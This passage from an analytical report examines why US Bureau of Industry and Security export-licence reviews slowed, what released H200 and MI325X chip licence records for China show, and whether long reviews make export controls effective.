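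BIS already has the numbers that could settle the matter. In her letter, Warren asked it to compare, by August 12, 2026, the applications it had received with those it had processed. The U.S. House of Representatives' *BIS Licensing Efficiency Act of 2026* (2026), a bill by Representative Meeks and the Republican Darrell Issa, would require such figures every quarter. BIS would have to report the average and median processing time for each destination and each classification number, so 3A090 chips would have their own figures for the first time. It would count calendar days from the exporter's submission to the day the exporter learns the decision, including days when the clock was stopped. Like Meeks's proposed amendment to ECRA, the bill also covers applications pending for 90 days or more. The reports would go to two congressional committees, and the bill does not require BIS to make them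 public.

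## Why reviews slowed

BIS's average processing time rose by 22 days between fiscal 2023 and calendar 2024, to 60 days, and by only two more in 2025. Most of the increase therefore came before the second Trump administration took office in January 2025. Most explanations for slow reviews concern later events (staff departures, pauses in licensing, closer control by BIS's leaders and a long government shutdown), so they cannot explain the 2024 increase. The January 2026 rule came too late to affect the 2024 or 2025 average.

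| Proposed cause | When it began | Early enough to explain the rise to 60 days? |
|---|---|---|
| Wider controls and harder cases | 2022 and 2023 | Yes |
| More disputes between agencies | By late 2023 | Yes |
| Too few licensing staff for the work | Before 2025 | Yes |
| Departure of about a fifth of the staff | Early 2025 | No |
| Pauses in licensing | February 2025 | No |
| Personal review by BIS's leaders | February 2025 | No |
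| Conditions negotiated deal by deal | 2025 | No |
| 43-day shutdown | October 2025 | No |
| Case-by-case review of H200s | January 2026 | No |

The causes that began in 2025 could still explain why BIS processed far fewer applications that year, why its queue probably grew, and why exporters reported waits of half a year or more for China. A cause that holds up a few applications for a very long time would have these effects without raising the average processing time, which leaves out undecided applications.

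### Wider controls and harder cases

New controls can slow reviews by adding applications for sales that used to need no licence. Those applications also often raise difficult questions, such as who owns the buyer or whether the chip could serve a military user.

The dates fit this explanation, though chips account for only part of it. The average rose from 26 to 37 days in fiscal 2022, which ended just before BIS issued its first AI chip controls. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 and the export controls that followed are a more likely cause of that rise. In fiscal 2023, the first year with chip controls in force, the average rose by one day. BIS widened the chip controls in October 2023, and its next published average was 60 days.

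Chips were not the only items affected that autumn. In late October 2023, BIS also paused new licences for many firearms exports to private buyers, and it replaced the pause with a new rule in spring 2024. BIS had processed about 6,100 applications for firearms and related items in fiscal 2023. If the pause added 100 days to 2,000 applications (both invented figures), and BIS decided about 40,000 applications of all kinds in 2024, the average would rise by

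2,000 × 100 ÷ 40,000 = 5 days

So a policy that had nothing to do with chips could account for a noticeable part of the increase.

Much of the increase in review times after fiscal 2021 must be due to harder cases or to officials spending longer on each one, rather than to the number of applications. GAO found that Export Administration, the part of BIS that handles licensing, had 217 funded posts in fiscal 2013 and 218 in fiscal 2024. Over roughly the same period, the number of applications processed grew by 53 percent, from about 114 per post to 174. But BIS processed even more applications in fiscal 2021, with about the same number of posts, and took only 26 days on average.

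BIS could not tell GAO which cause had slowed reviews. Its workload figures count applications but not the hours each one takes. BIS had last produced a workforce plan for the whole bureau in 2016, and it stopped mentioning that plan in its budget requests after fiscal 2017.

More money had brought almost no new licensing staff. BIS's annual funding grew by $97 million between fiscal 2013 and 2024, roughly doubling before inflation, and the bureau gained 182 funded posts. Only one went to Export Administration, which handles licensing, while 104 went to a new office for the security of communications technology and 76 to enforcement.

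### Disputes between agencies

A dispute can add weeks to a review, and BIS's Operating Committee already had more disputes than it could handle after the chip rules of October 2023. GAO describes a change in procedure that may have added to them. Defense Department officials complained that BIS had removed conditions from seven licences after the committee had agreed on them. BIS replied that most of the deleted conditions either repeated promises the exporter had made or did not apply to the sale. In 2023 it agreed to stop deleting conditions that conflicted with its guidance and to send such cases to the dispute process instead. BIS told GAO that sending cases there lengthens processing times.

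Poor access to files slows ordinary reviews too. BIS writes reports on the reliability of foreign buyers and stores them on a classified website that few officials at Defense and Energy can open. Energy officials said they did not always know a report existed, so they might not look for one.

Disputes are too rare to explain most of the increase in the average. An average rise of 22 days across 40,000 applications adds up to 880,000 extra days of waiting. If each dispute added 100 days, it would take about 8,800 more disputes to account for that total, but the Operating Committee reviewed only 614 cases in fiscal 2023. Disputes could explain much more of the wait for advanced chips, where the agencies have more to disagree about.

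Disagreement does not always stop an approval. The Commerce Department cleared Chinese companies to handle Nvidia chips despite the concerns of cabinet officials and intelligence agencies, according to *Commerce Department under pressure for delaying export controls on Nvidia chips* (Robbins, Schmitz and Larson, 2026).

### Staff losses

BIS has lost 101 employees since 2024, or 19 percent of its staff, according to the Bloomberg article in Transport Topics, which cites the Office of Personnel Management, the government's personnel agency. GAO's figures support that percentage. BIS had 585 funded posts at the end of fiscal 2024, of which 52 were vacant:

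101 ÷ (585 − 52) ≈ 19 percent

Senator Warren's letter to the Commerce Department, on the Senate Banking Committee's website, gives a similar figure of "roughly 20%", but for the whole department. That figure comes from GAO's *Federal Workforce* (2026), which counts everyone who left Commerce in 2025 without subtracting new hires. The department's workforce shrank by about 14 percent that year, so BIS appears to have lost a larger share of its staff than Commerce did overall.

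Nearly a fifth of Export Administration's staff have also left, according to Bloomberg, including at least 15 licensing officers and the director responsible for semiconductor licences. Ten of the unit's 12 most senior posts have changed hands since the start of 2025. These figures may understate the effect on chip licences. Two former officials said that BIS had been "one employee deep" in many technologies even before the departures, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Led by Project 2025 Contributors, BIS Resumes Certain Licenses* (2025). When that employee leaves, applications may have to wait until someone else learns the subject. Exporters told CSIS that BIS was slow to assign officers to their applications and had too few people who understood semiconductors.

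The loss of staff roughly matches the fall in output. In fiscal 2023, BIS processed 174 applications for each of Export Administration's 218 posts. If a fifth of those posts were empty in 2025, the figure for the remaining staff was almost the same:

30,500 ÷ (218 × 0.8) ≈ 175

This looks like a smaller staff working at its old pace, but the evidence is only suggestive because people left over many months, some posts were already vacant in 2023, and exporters filed fewer applications in 2025.

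The departures cannot explain the 2024 average, though an earlier staff shortage might explain some of it. In February 2025 the law blog International Trade Insights described processing times as already long and the licensing office as understaffed. Two industry officials told Export Compliance Daily that the Biden administration's chip rules had worsened the shortage by causing a surge in applications. BIS's total number of applications had not surged by fiscal 2023, so the strain probably arose because the new applications were difficult or because they fell to a few specialists.

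BIS lost the time that departing staff had been spending on reviews, whatever their reasons for leaving. A person familiar with BIS's operations told Bloomberg that many of them were disgruntled and did not want to change how they worked.

BIS has focused its hiring on enforcement. For fiscal 2026 it asked Congress for an extra $132 million, partly to hire almost 200 special agents, according to Export Compliance Daily. It received a 23 percent increase, most of it for enforcement, and aimed to add 100 staff by July 2026, Bloomberg reports. For fiscal 2027 BIS has requested $450 million, including funding for more than 300 further enforcement posts, according to the website Legis1. Enforcement agents investigate illegal exports and do not decide licence applications, so this hiring may do little to shorten reviews.

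### The pauses of early 2025

In early February 2025, BIS stopped processing many new applications. Licensing officers said they had instructions to "hold without action" everything filed after February 5, according to the law firm Buchanan's note *Department of Commerce Pauses Processing of All New Export License Applications*.

BIS did not announce the pause, and the Semiconductor Industry Association told its members that BIS had "not instituted a formal hold", according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Bombarded With Questions, Export Licensing Backlog Amid Policy Review*. The association said that acting under secretary James Rockas had asked to review licences, and that officers had put some applications on hold while they waited. The distinction made little difference to exporters, because the EAR do not stop the 90-day clock for either reason.

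By late February, BIS had sent some of the held applications to other agencies, and it approved at least one licence on February 25. Several lawyers believed BIS was still holding the most sensitive applications, such as those for advanced technology bound for China. BIS then lifted and reimposed the pause more than once, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Still 'Discussing' Replacement for AI Diffusion, Seeing Lengthy Licensing Times* (2025).

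That June, BIS official Tim Mooney told an advisory committee of exporters that licences were moving, but some were taking "a little bit longer". One member replied that they had not seen a licence come out since January. Katherine Moy, a trade lawyer at Microsoft, said the process had "basically ground to a halt" over the previous six months.

A pause can frustrate exporters this much and still have a small effect on the annual average. By the estimate in the previous section, exporters filed about 34,600 applications in 2025, or 95 a day. Suppose BIS holds every new application for a month and then catches up at once. An application filed on the first day waits 30 extra days and one filed on the last day waits hardly any, so the average extra wait is 15 days:

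30 × 95 × 15 ÷ 30,500 ≈ 1.4 days

A three-month pause would have nine times the effect, because it catches three times as many applications and holds each of them three times as long:

90 × 95 × 45 ÷ 30,500 ≈ 12.6 days

The real effect depends on how quickly BIS cleared the backlog, and it seems to have been slow. Thousands of applications were still unresolved in August 2025, according to *US Commerce Disorganization Stalls Thousands of Export Approvals* (2025), a Reuters report carried by Marine Link. They included applications to send sensors and radars to Latin America, so the delays extended beyond China and chips.

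One US official told Reuters that the backlog was the longest in more than three decades. *Opportunities Amid The Challenges Of Trump's BIS Shake-Up* (Timura and Toussaint, 2026) cites the Reuters report for the claim that processing times were at their highest in more than 30 years. The official spoke only about the backlog, which is a different measure from processing time.

In May 2025 BIS was also suspending and revoking licences for some exports to China, including chip design software, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Halting Many China-Related Exports, With More to Come, Sources Say* (2025). An exporter that loses a licence has to stop shipping, but BIS's processing times do not include that interruption.

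### Personal review by BIS's leaders

Jeffrey Kessler became under secretary in March 2025. Several people told Bloomberg that he has insisted on being able to review and veto nearly every licence, whereas his predecessors rarely weighed in on individual applications. The EAR give the under secretary a role in appeals but do not define one in ordinary reviews.

The practice began before Kessler arrived. A former official wrote to senators in February 2025 that staff were printing out applications the agencies had already agreed on so that Rockas could decide them himself. The official called this a "direct violation of ECRA", according to Export Compliance Daily.

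Kessler's personal review creates a bottleneck because every file has to pass through one office. BIS handles more than a hundred licences a day. Spending five minutes on each of 100 would take him more than eight hours, so he must either check most of them very quickly or focus on a few. Bloomberg reports that he now has a computer system that speeds up the checks and lets him block any licence.

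The averages suggest that any long delays from Kessler's review affect a minority of applications. The 2025 average rose by two days. If his review had added ten days to every application, the average should have risen by about ten, unless other steps had become faster. But if he approves most licences quickly and holds a few, the average will hardly change until he releases them. This would fit what exporters told CSIS about China applications that appear to wait for guidance at the final approval stage.

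Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may also be slowing reviews. Several people told Bloomberg that he often demands the final word and has delayed chip licences. Former officials also describe "micromanaging" under him in CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling* (2026). The person familiar with BIS's operations called Bloomberg's account of Lutnick's involvement false. They agreed that the administration had taken more control of BIS's work but denied that this had caused a backlog. A White House spokesman described BIS's approach as "nimble and hands-on".

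Personal control can also make a review faster. Companies that complain about delays say Kessler tells them to call him to get a licence approved, and he reportedly hurried H200 approvals. If so, an exporter's wait depends partly on whether it can reach him. Several companies told CSIS they had hired law firms with personal connections to BIS officials just to learn the status of their applications. Smaller exporters may be unable to afford this.

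Restricted contact with exporters may also have slowed reviews. At a staff meeting in March 2025, Kessler urged officials to talk to exporters only about pending applications, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Industry Preparing for Tighter China Restrictions, Penalties as Questions Surround BIS Policy* (2025). An exporter that cannot ask for advice before filing is more likely to leave something out, and officers then have to send questions or return the application. However, BIS answered 35,516 telephone and email inquiries in fiscal 2025, about 4,800 more than the year before, according to its annual report. Some of the increase may have come from exporters asking why their licences were late.

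### The 43-day shutdown

Much of the federal government closed from October 1 to November 12, 2025, because Congress had not passed a budget.

The shutdown could have had a large effect on the number of applications processed. The person familiar with BIS's operations attributed the 25 percent fall in 2025 partly to the shutdown and partly to a 15 percent drop in applications. Together, the two could account for all of it if BIS processed nothing for 43 days and did not catch up before the end of the year:

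0.85 × (365 − 43) ÷ 365 ≈ 0.75

But this would mean the pauses and staff losses had no effect on output, which is hard to believe. BIS also says that the shutdown slowed reviews, not that it stopped them.

The shutdown could also have added about ten days to the 2025 average. This estimate assumes that about 5,200 applications were pending when the shutdown began, all reviews stopped, exporters kept filing at the same rate, and BIS decided all the delayed applications by December 31. BIS could therefore fairly argue that it might have matched or beaten its 2024 average without the shutdown. Any delayed applications that it decided after December will raise the 2026 average instead.

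The shutdown cannot be the main reason for exporters' complaints, because chip exporters had already reported 76-day waits for sales to allies in the first half of 2025, and Reuters described the backlog in August. BIS also seems able to recover from a shutdown. FreightWaves' *Patience tried by export license backlog* described a heavy backlog after the 35-day shutdown that ended in January 2019, but BIS reviews took an average of 23 days in fiscal 2020.

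### The H20 licences

Some licence applications have waited on decisions that reviewers cannot make. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update*, a law firm's survey, reports that the US government increasingly uses export controls as a foreign policy tool. In September 2025, for example, BIS extended licence requirements to companies at least half owned by parties on the Entity List and certain other lists. It suspended that rule in November after trade talks between President Trump and President Xi Jinping of China. When controls are part of a negotiation, officials may have reason to leave an application open even after reviewers have resolved every question about the chip and the buyer.

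A licence can depend on a political agreement, as it did with Nvidia's H20 chip. Sales to China stopped after the government required licences for the chip in April 2025. On July 14 Nvidia said the government had assured it that it would get the licences, and Lutnick and other officials confirmed that sales could go ahead. More than two weeks later, sources told Reuters that BIS had issued none, although billions of dollars of orders depended on them.

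The government granted the first licences in August. Nvidia said in its quarterly filing that month that it could now sell to some Chinese customers but had not yet shipped any chips under the licences. Officials expected the government to receive at least 15 percent of the revenue from these sales, although no regulation required this. Because ECRA bans licence fees, this was as questionable as the later plan to take a quarter of H200 revenue.

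Reuters presented the wait as the most prominent example of paralysis at BIS. Bargaining over the government's share is another possible reason, and the dates alone cannot show which mattered more. The wait was also not long by BIS's standards when measured from the July 14 assurance, since even the last day of August was only 48 days later, less than the 62-day average for the year. It looked like a delay because senior officials had already announced the outcome. For Nvidia, the interruption had lasted about four months, since the April licence requirement.

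The licences did not guarantee sales, and BIS's approval was only one of the conditions for shipping chips to China. BIS's annual report nevertheless lists the H20 restriction among its achievements for 2025.

### Chips for the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia

In May 2025 President Trump visited the Gulf and announced investment and technology agreements with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE). BIS says it helped negotiate partnerships that let the two countries buy advanced US chips "under strong security conditions".

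Licences for Nvidia and Cerebras, another US chip company, required the Gulf countries to match them dollar for dollar with investment in the United States, according to Tom's Hardware's *Approvals for Nvidia and AMD AI chip exports to China stall*. In November 2025, six months after the agreements, the Commerce Department authorised sales of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 processors, or their equivalent, to each of two companies, G42 in the UAE and Humain in Saudi Arabia.

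Such terms slow a review because officials have to negotiate each licence separately. A licensing officer can judge a data centre's security plan, but not whether a promised investment is large enough or whether the buyer would have made it anyway. Those questions go to senior officials, who also handle other negotiations. There are too few Gulf licences to affect BIS's average processing time much, but the talks can take up the time of officials who also approve other chip exports.

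Nazak Nikakhtar, who was acting head of BIS during Trump's first term, defends the approach. She told Bloomberg that the confidential requirements for each licence were more stringent than the Biden administration's planned country-wide limits on chips. Negotiated terms can fit a particular buyer better than a general limit, but these terms are secret, so outsiders cannot easily check whether they are stricter.

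The UAE's position changed again in July 2026, when BIS altered the country's status under the EAR. Senator Warren, in a statement she quotes in her letter, said this gave G42 "license-free access to advanced AI chips". She objects that the technology could reach China. By her account, G42 went from negotiating individual licences to needing none for these chips in about 14 months.

The change also removes sales that no longer need a licence from BIS's processing-time figures. If these were among the slower applications, the average will fall slightly, even though BIS is no faster at reviewing the rest.

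### BIS's reply

BIS denies that its reviews are too slow. In its fiscal 2025 report, it says it processed licences "expeditiously", averaging well below 90 days, about the same as in 2024 despite the shutdown. It also says it ended the Biden administration's practice of "rubber-stamping" applications.

BIS cites licences to supply companies on the Entity List as evidence of rubber-stamping. The Biden administration granted more than 2,100 of them, mostly to supply the Chinese companies SMIC and Huawei, while BIS granted 16 new ones between April and December 2025. At the Biden administration's average pace, BIS would have granted about 390 in those nine months.

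Those licences made up only about 1 or 2 percent of applications to BIS, and their number doesn't show how carefully officials reviewed them. The average processing time reached 60 days in 2024, which doesn't suggest that the Biden administration approved licences hastily in its last year. BIS's two claims are also in some tension, because the average should have risen by more than two days if officials began examining applications much more closely in 2025. Both claims could be true if BIS examined a small group of applications much more closely and left many of those undecided.

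In her letter to Lutnick and Kessler, Warren asks for the number of applications received. She also asks how many employees have left BIS and how many it has replaced, whether the two men personally review applications, whether BIS is refusing to process some of them, and whether the committees that settle disputes still meet regularly. The answers to these further questions would help to separate the causes of the slowdown.

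The bill by Representatives Meeks and Issa would also order GAO to audit BIS's licence reviews, according to House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats. GAO's 2025 study used staffing data only up to fiscal 2024, before the pauses, the departures and Kessler's arrival.

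## What the released H200 and MI325X licence records show

On November 19, 2026, Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published BIS records of applications to sell Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X AI chips to China. BIS normally keeps such information confidential, but Mast used his authority under ECRA to release it.

Companies asked to export 3,444,160 of these chips between December 2025 and May 2026. BIS approved 879,868 of them in 21 applications, according to J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026). That is about a quarter of the volume requested:

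879,868 ÷ 3,444,160 ≈ 25.5 percent

BIS compiled the figures in a summary dated May 11, 2026, so they cover little more than five months. The summary may come from a confidential list of H200 applications that the Commerce Department gave Congress. Kessler mentioned that list at a July 14 hearing, Shepardson and Freifeld reported for Reuters.

### What the 25.5 percent measures

The 25.5 percent is a share of chips, so it is not comparable with BIS's usual approval rates, which are shares of applications. In fiscal 2022 BIS denied or returned about 30 percent of applications for China, according to testimony by Alan Estevez quoted by the news site ijiwei, so it approved about 70 percent. If BIS had approved every H200 application but cut each one to a quarter of its size, it would have approved 100 percent of applications but 25 percent of chips.

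BIS had not approved the other 2,564,292 chips by May 11. Some may have been in applications that were still pending or that BIS had denied or returned, and others may have been cut from applications that BIS approved. The totals do not separate these groups, so the number of chips still pending could be anywhere from zero to the full 2,564,292, which is almost three times the number approved.

The number requested may also exceed what Chinese companies wanted to buy. A buyer can appear in applications from Nvidia, AMD and several server makers, even if it expects to buy from only one. An exporter that expects BIS to reduce its request has a reason to ask for more than it needs. In early February, Chinese customers were holding back orders until they knew whether they would get licences and on what conditions, according to Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chip Sales to China Held Up by US State Department*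 (2026). Much of the requested volume was therefore probably based on conditional contracts.

The committee named four of the approved buyers, all of which are on the Defense Department's list of Chinese military companies.

| Buyer | Chips approved | Share of all approved chips |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent and its subsidiaries | 150,000 | 17.0% |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | 8.5% |
| Baidu | 43,000 | 4.9% |
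| BYD | 4,000 | 0.5% |
| All other buyers | 607,868 | 69.1% |

Part of the request for Tencent is also public. On December 19, 2025, Nvidia applied to export 445,000 H200s to the company. The 150,000 chips that BIS approved for Tencent and its subsidiaries are about a third of that number, and a smaller share of the total requested if other exporters also applied to supply Tencent or its subsidiaries.

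### How long the reviews took

BIS must have decided the approved applications by May 11, the date of the summary, so each review took at most the time from filing to that day.

| Filing date | Why the date matters | Longest possible review |
|---|---|---|
| December 1, 2025 | Earliest date in the period covered | 161 days |
| December 19, 2025 | Nvidia's application for Tencent | 143 days |
| January 15, 2026 | Case-by-case review takes effect | 116 days |
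| February 10, 2026 | 90 days before the summary | 90 days |

Any application filed after February 10 that BIS approved by May 11 met the 90-day limit, even counting the days when the clock was stopped. Whether older applications met the limit depends on how many days BIS could exclude.

If an application filed on December 19 was still pending on the date of the summary, its total processing time would be at least 143 days. BIS's average and a list of approvals both exclude pending applications.

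News reports help set a minimum processing time for the December applications. On February 3, Reuters cited a Financial Times report that H200 sales were still waiting for a US national security review. If BIS had issued no licences by then, an application filed on December 19 took at least 46 days. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026) reports that three weeks later David Peters, the Commerce Department's assistant secretary for export enforcement, told Mast's committee that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s to China. If BIS had still issued no licences, the minimum rises to 67 days, but this evidence is weaker because a company can hold a licence without having sold anything. Nvidia's chief financial officer was also already speaking of approvals by about March, so BIS may have granted a few licences early.

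If BIS approved Nvidia's December application for Tencent by the date of the summary, the review probably took between 46 and 143 days. That range includes BIS's overall average of 62 days and the averages of 77 and 90 days for China in 2022, so the public dates don't show whether BIS reviewed this application more slowly than others.

Part of the processing time was unrelated to reviewing the buyer. President Trump announced on December 8 that he would allow H200 sales, according to the rule that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued five weeks later. Nvidia's application for Tencent spent its first 27 days under a presumption of denial that the president had already promised to lift. Nvidia could not have supplied the nine certifications in December because BIS had not yet written them. It would have had to add them later, and BIS may have paused the processing clock while it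 did.

Nvidia described the wait as more than half a year, which means at least 183 days. If the companies filed all their applications in the period the summary covers, no approval in it can have taken that long. Nvidia may have been counting applications that BIS decided after May 11, or steps that follow a decision, such as laboratory tests. The July hearing at which Kessler said shipments had begun was 207 days after December 19, which would fit Nvidia's description.

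### The limit of 75,000 chips per buyer

Alibaba's approved volume is exactly 75,000 chips, which matches the per-company ceiling that Bloomberg reported officials were discussing in March. Tencent's is exactly twice that. The ceiling appears to have been in the licences by mid-May. According to The Next Web's *US clears H200 sales to 10 Chinese firms*, their terms allowed each approved customer up to 75,000 H200s.

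The US supply test is an unlikely source of the 75,000-chip ceiling that Bloomberg described, because it limits how many chips can go to China in total but not how many one company can buy. The ceiling would also count AMD's and Nvidia's chips together. AMD and Nvidia have separate US orders to fill, so the no-delay condition would give officials no reason to allow Alibaba fewer H200s if it had also bought AMD chips. The ceiling makes more sense as a way to keep any one Chinese company from building a very large cluster of chips.

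Baidu and BYD received fewer than 75,000 chips, perhaps because they asked for fewer. Tencent's 150,000 is harder to explain. Officials may have treated a subsidiary as a separate buyer, counted Nvidia's and AMD's chips separately after all, or raised the limit for some companies. In August James gave a third figure of up to 100,000 chips each for Tencent and ByteDance.

The totals suggest that Tencent was not the only exception. After subtracting the four named buyers, 607,868 approved chips remain:

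607,868 ÷ 75,000 ≈ 8.1

At 75,000 each, the remaining chips would need at least nine more buyers, or 13 in all. Reuters' sources counted only about ten in May. If there were exactly ten, the other six would have received an average of about 101,000 chips each. But the count was approximate and may have left out small buyers, so these figures give reason to doubt a uniform ceiling but don't rule one out.

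After Mast released the records, the Commerce Department did not mention a ceiling per buyer in its public explanation. It said only that its approach to the H200 "is based on" the January rule, which sets no such limit. Nvidia said its approvals came with "strict conditions and limited volumes", according to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). The limited volumes could reflect a ceiling per buyer, the 50 percent cap or both.

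### Pressure to approve and objections

Kessler reportedly pressed staff to speed up H200 approvals, sometimes over other departments' objections, but the timing limits how much of the released data his pressure can explain. The Information wrote in November that Kessler had applied the pressure "in recent months", while BIS had granted all the licences in the summary by May 11. He may have been pushing later applications instead. BIS also licensed ZTE Kangxun Telecom, a unit of the telecoms equipment maker ZTE, and the server maker Maginfra, according to Hindustan Times' *ZTE among Chinese firms licensed to purchase Nvidia's H200 chips, documents show* (2026). In July, Reuters described both companies as among the latest to receive approval.

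Pressure to hurry does not prove that a review was short, either, since an official has more reason to demand a decision on an application that has waited five months than on one that arrived last week. But if its sources are right, the report does contradict the idea that BIS's leadership wanted these applications to wait.

Other departments may have caused some of the delay. The Financial Times reported that the State Department was involved in the security review that held up H200 sales in February, though Reuters could not immediately verify this. If that report and the one about Kessler are both accurate, the State Department slowed the first approvals and Kessler later tried to speed up the process. Neither report names the applications, so they may describe different cases.

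Kessler could properly tell staff to issue a disputed licence once the dispute process had ended, but doing so before the opposing agency had a chance to appeal would break the rules. Senator Warren's question about whether the dispute committees still meet regularly is therefore relevant to the H200 licences as well as to delays.

Commerce defends its decisions by pointing to the security requirements in the January rule. Chris McGuire, a former US official, told Reuters that the approvals call into question whether the department conducted "any serious national security review". He objected that more than 30 percent of the chips sent to China had gone to companies the Defense Department lists as military. The four buyers in the table account for 30.9 percent of the chips BIS approved, not of the chips exporters shipped. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips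 for China* (2026) cites Bloomberg Law as reporting that the Defense Department added some of the approved buyers to its list only after BIS had cleared their licences. Reviewers could not have relied on the listing in those cases, although they may have known the facts behind it.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee also accuses Nvidia of relying on "possible chip-smuggling fronts" to supply its Chinese customers. It names Maginfra, New Matrix Information Technologies and Aivres Systems, which appear on several of Nvidia's applications. The committee bases its concern on public reports about the risk that these companies would divert chips, which fall well short of proving that they did.

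New Matrix shows why such intermediaries are difficult to review. BIS approved it to build H200s into AI computers, but it had little history for reviewers to judge. AiSeek's *US approves New Matrix for H200 chips* (2026) reports that the company was about 17 months old when reporters looked into it, and that the New York Times found little evidence of its presence in China. Its website listed no employees or vacancies. The approval alone doesn't show whether reviewers spent months looking for more information or accepted the exporter's description within days.

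### From approval to delivery

A BIS licence permits an export but does not require one. In the released decision records, BIS marked the approved licences "Approved, not shipped", so headlines about approved "sales" are easy to misread. The label describes the status in May, and some chips shipped later.

| Date in 2026 | Reported position |
|---|---|
| February 24 | Nvidia has sold no H200s to China |
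| May 14 | About ten Chinese companies have approval, and none has received a chip |
| July 14 | Shipments have begun, but Kessler calls them "very few" |
| August | ByteDance and Tencent receive their first deliveries |
| November 14 | An estimated 600,000 chips are waiting in Hong Kong |
| November 17 | Nvidia says it has stopped selling licensed H200-generation chips to China |

Nvidia's revenue supports Kessler's description of the summer. H200 shipments to customers based in China made up less than 1 percent of its data-centre revenue in the quarter ending in July, according to AiSeek. For every $50 billion of that revenue, a full 1 percent would be $500 million, or 20,000 H200s at an assumed price of $25,000 each. That is about 2 percent of the volume BIS had approved.

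Several large Chinese internet companies have since obtained about 10,000 H200s each, people familiar with the matter told Reuters. If there are five such companies, they have about 50,000 chips in total, or about 6 percent of the approved volume.

*Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives a much higher estimate of 600,000 chips in Hong Kong, which would be 68 percent of all the chips BIS had approved by May. In July, Kessler said that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong combined (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). If Kessler was right, almost the whole stock must have arrived between mid-July and mid-November.

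That is possible, but it would show up in Nvidia's accounts and US customs receipts, which could confirm or refute the estimate. At the same assumed price, 600,000 chips would be worth $15 billion, enough to stand out in Nvidia's results for the following quarter, and the importers would have owed roughly $3.75 billion under the 25 percent tariff. Without such confirmation, about 10,000 chips per company is a safer guide to what Chinese buyers have received.

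A chip counted as "exported" may also be in a Hong Kong warehouse rather than in the mainland data centre where a company wants to train a model. BIS treats Hong Kong as part of China, so the chip still uses up part of the licence and, presumably, part of the room under the 50 percent cap.

### China's limits on purchases

Chinese buyers also need their own government's permission. Beijing at first limited H200 purchases to "special circumstances", which seemed to mean university research laboratories, according to the website 3DTested. Reuters wrote on February 3 that China had licensed purchases by leading Chinese companies a week earlier, but 3DTested described Beijing as still undecided after Nvidia's chief executive visited in late January.

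In May the Chinese government was telling its technology companies to wait, so companies with US licences received no chips. In July, Li (2026) found in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* that more companies held US approval, but deliveries remained negligible under scrutiny from both governments.

In August Beijing began to admit H200s under import licences, which, like the US, it grants case by case. ByteDance and Tencent received the first chips. According to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*, the two companies had to keep most of their US-licensed allowance outside the mainland, in Hong Kong, which does not have the electricity to run the chips. Stanciuc reports that Beijing was still holding back approvals in November.

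The Tencent case gives a rough idea of how much of the wait came after BIS's decision. Reports of the first deliveries appeared by August 21, which was 245 days after Nvidia's application of December 19. BIS had approved chips for Tencent by May 11, day 143 at the latest:

245 − 143 = 102 days

At least about 100 days, or two fifths of the total, probably passed after approval. This estimate assumes that the chips delivered in August came under a licence in the summary. Beijing was not necessarily responsible for all of those days, because US testing and import procedures also follow approval. For most of the chips BIS approved, the wait was still going on in November.

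Weak demand for the H200 might also explain the low deliveries. James reports that Chinese-made chips had taken over much of the market by the time the first H200s arrived. But mainland prices suggest that some buyers still wanted the H200. A university procurement result of October 21 listed two H200 cards at 437,350 yuan each, and by late October one quote for an eight-chip server was about three times its level of a year earlier, according to EconoTimes. This evidence is limited to one small procurement and one quote, which may not have led to a sale. Still, the quote tripled while hundreds of thousands of chips may have been sitting in Hong Kong, which suggests a barrier between Hong Kong and the mainland more than a lack of buyers.

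Nvidia has stopped supplying the chips. Colette Kress, then its interim chief executive, announced this on an earnings call on November 17, two days before Mast released the records. The company told Reuters that it had stopped "despite receiving some licenses", but did not say whether the reason was Beijing's import limits, political pressure in Washington or its own commercial plans.

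## Whether long reviews make a control effective

By November 2026 Chinese companies had received far fewer H200s than BIS had licensed, so the rules alone are a poor guide to how tightly the controls bind. People who call a control strict may mean any of these:

- **Nominal control:** what the rules allow and forbid on paper.
- **Effective control:** the limit that buyers meet in practice, measured by what reaches them and when.
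- **Success in the security aim:** whether that limit leaves a rival's armed forces or AI industry weaker than they would otherwise have been.

Review times bear most directly on effective control, because a buyer cannot use the chips while BIS is deciding. Success is harder to judge, partly because officials disagree about what it would look like. *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (Khawam, 2026) reports that White House adviser David Sacks would rather have Chinese AI systems run on American chips than give China a reason to develop its own. On that view, a long wait is a failure because it sends buyers to Huawei. Chris McGuire, the former official who criticised the H200 approvals, would ban all AI chip exports to China and presumably count the same wait as a partial success.

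### A slow licence and a leaky ban

A permissive rule with long waits can restrict a buyer more than a ban that the buyer evades. Suppose a Chinese company wants 100,000 chips. Under the permissive rule BIS approves the whole order, but the chips take ten months to arrive. Under the ban BIS approves nothing, and smugglers deliver 40,000 chips after two months. Multiplying chips by months of use gives the computing time the company has had so far:

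| Months since the order | Permissive rule, ten-month wait | Ban with smuggling |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 chip-months | 160,000 chip-months |
| 12 | 200,000 | 400,000 |
| 18 | 800,000 | 640,000 |
| 24 | 1,400,000 | 880,000 |

For about the first 15 months, the company's total computing time is higher under the ban. After that, the total is higher under the permissive rule, and the gap keeps growing. All the figures are invented, but in general a wait restricts a buyer for a limited time, while a ban permanently keeps some chips away even if others get through.

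### The argument from delay

The argument that longer reviews mean tighter control has four premises:

1. The delay falls on the sales that threaten security.
2. Delayed chips are lost to the buyer and do not merely arrive late.
3. Buyers cannot get comparable products from someone else.
4. Buyers cannot get the same chips, or the use of them, by another route.

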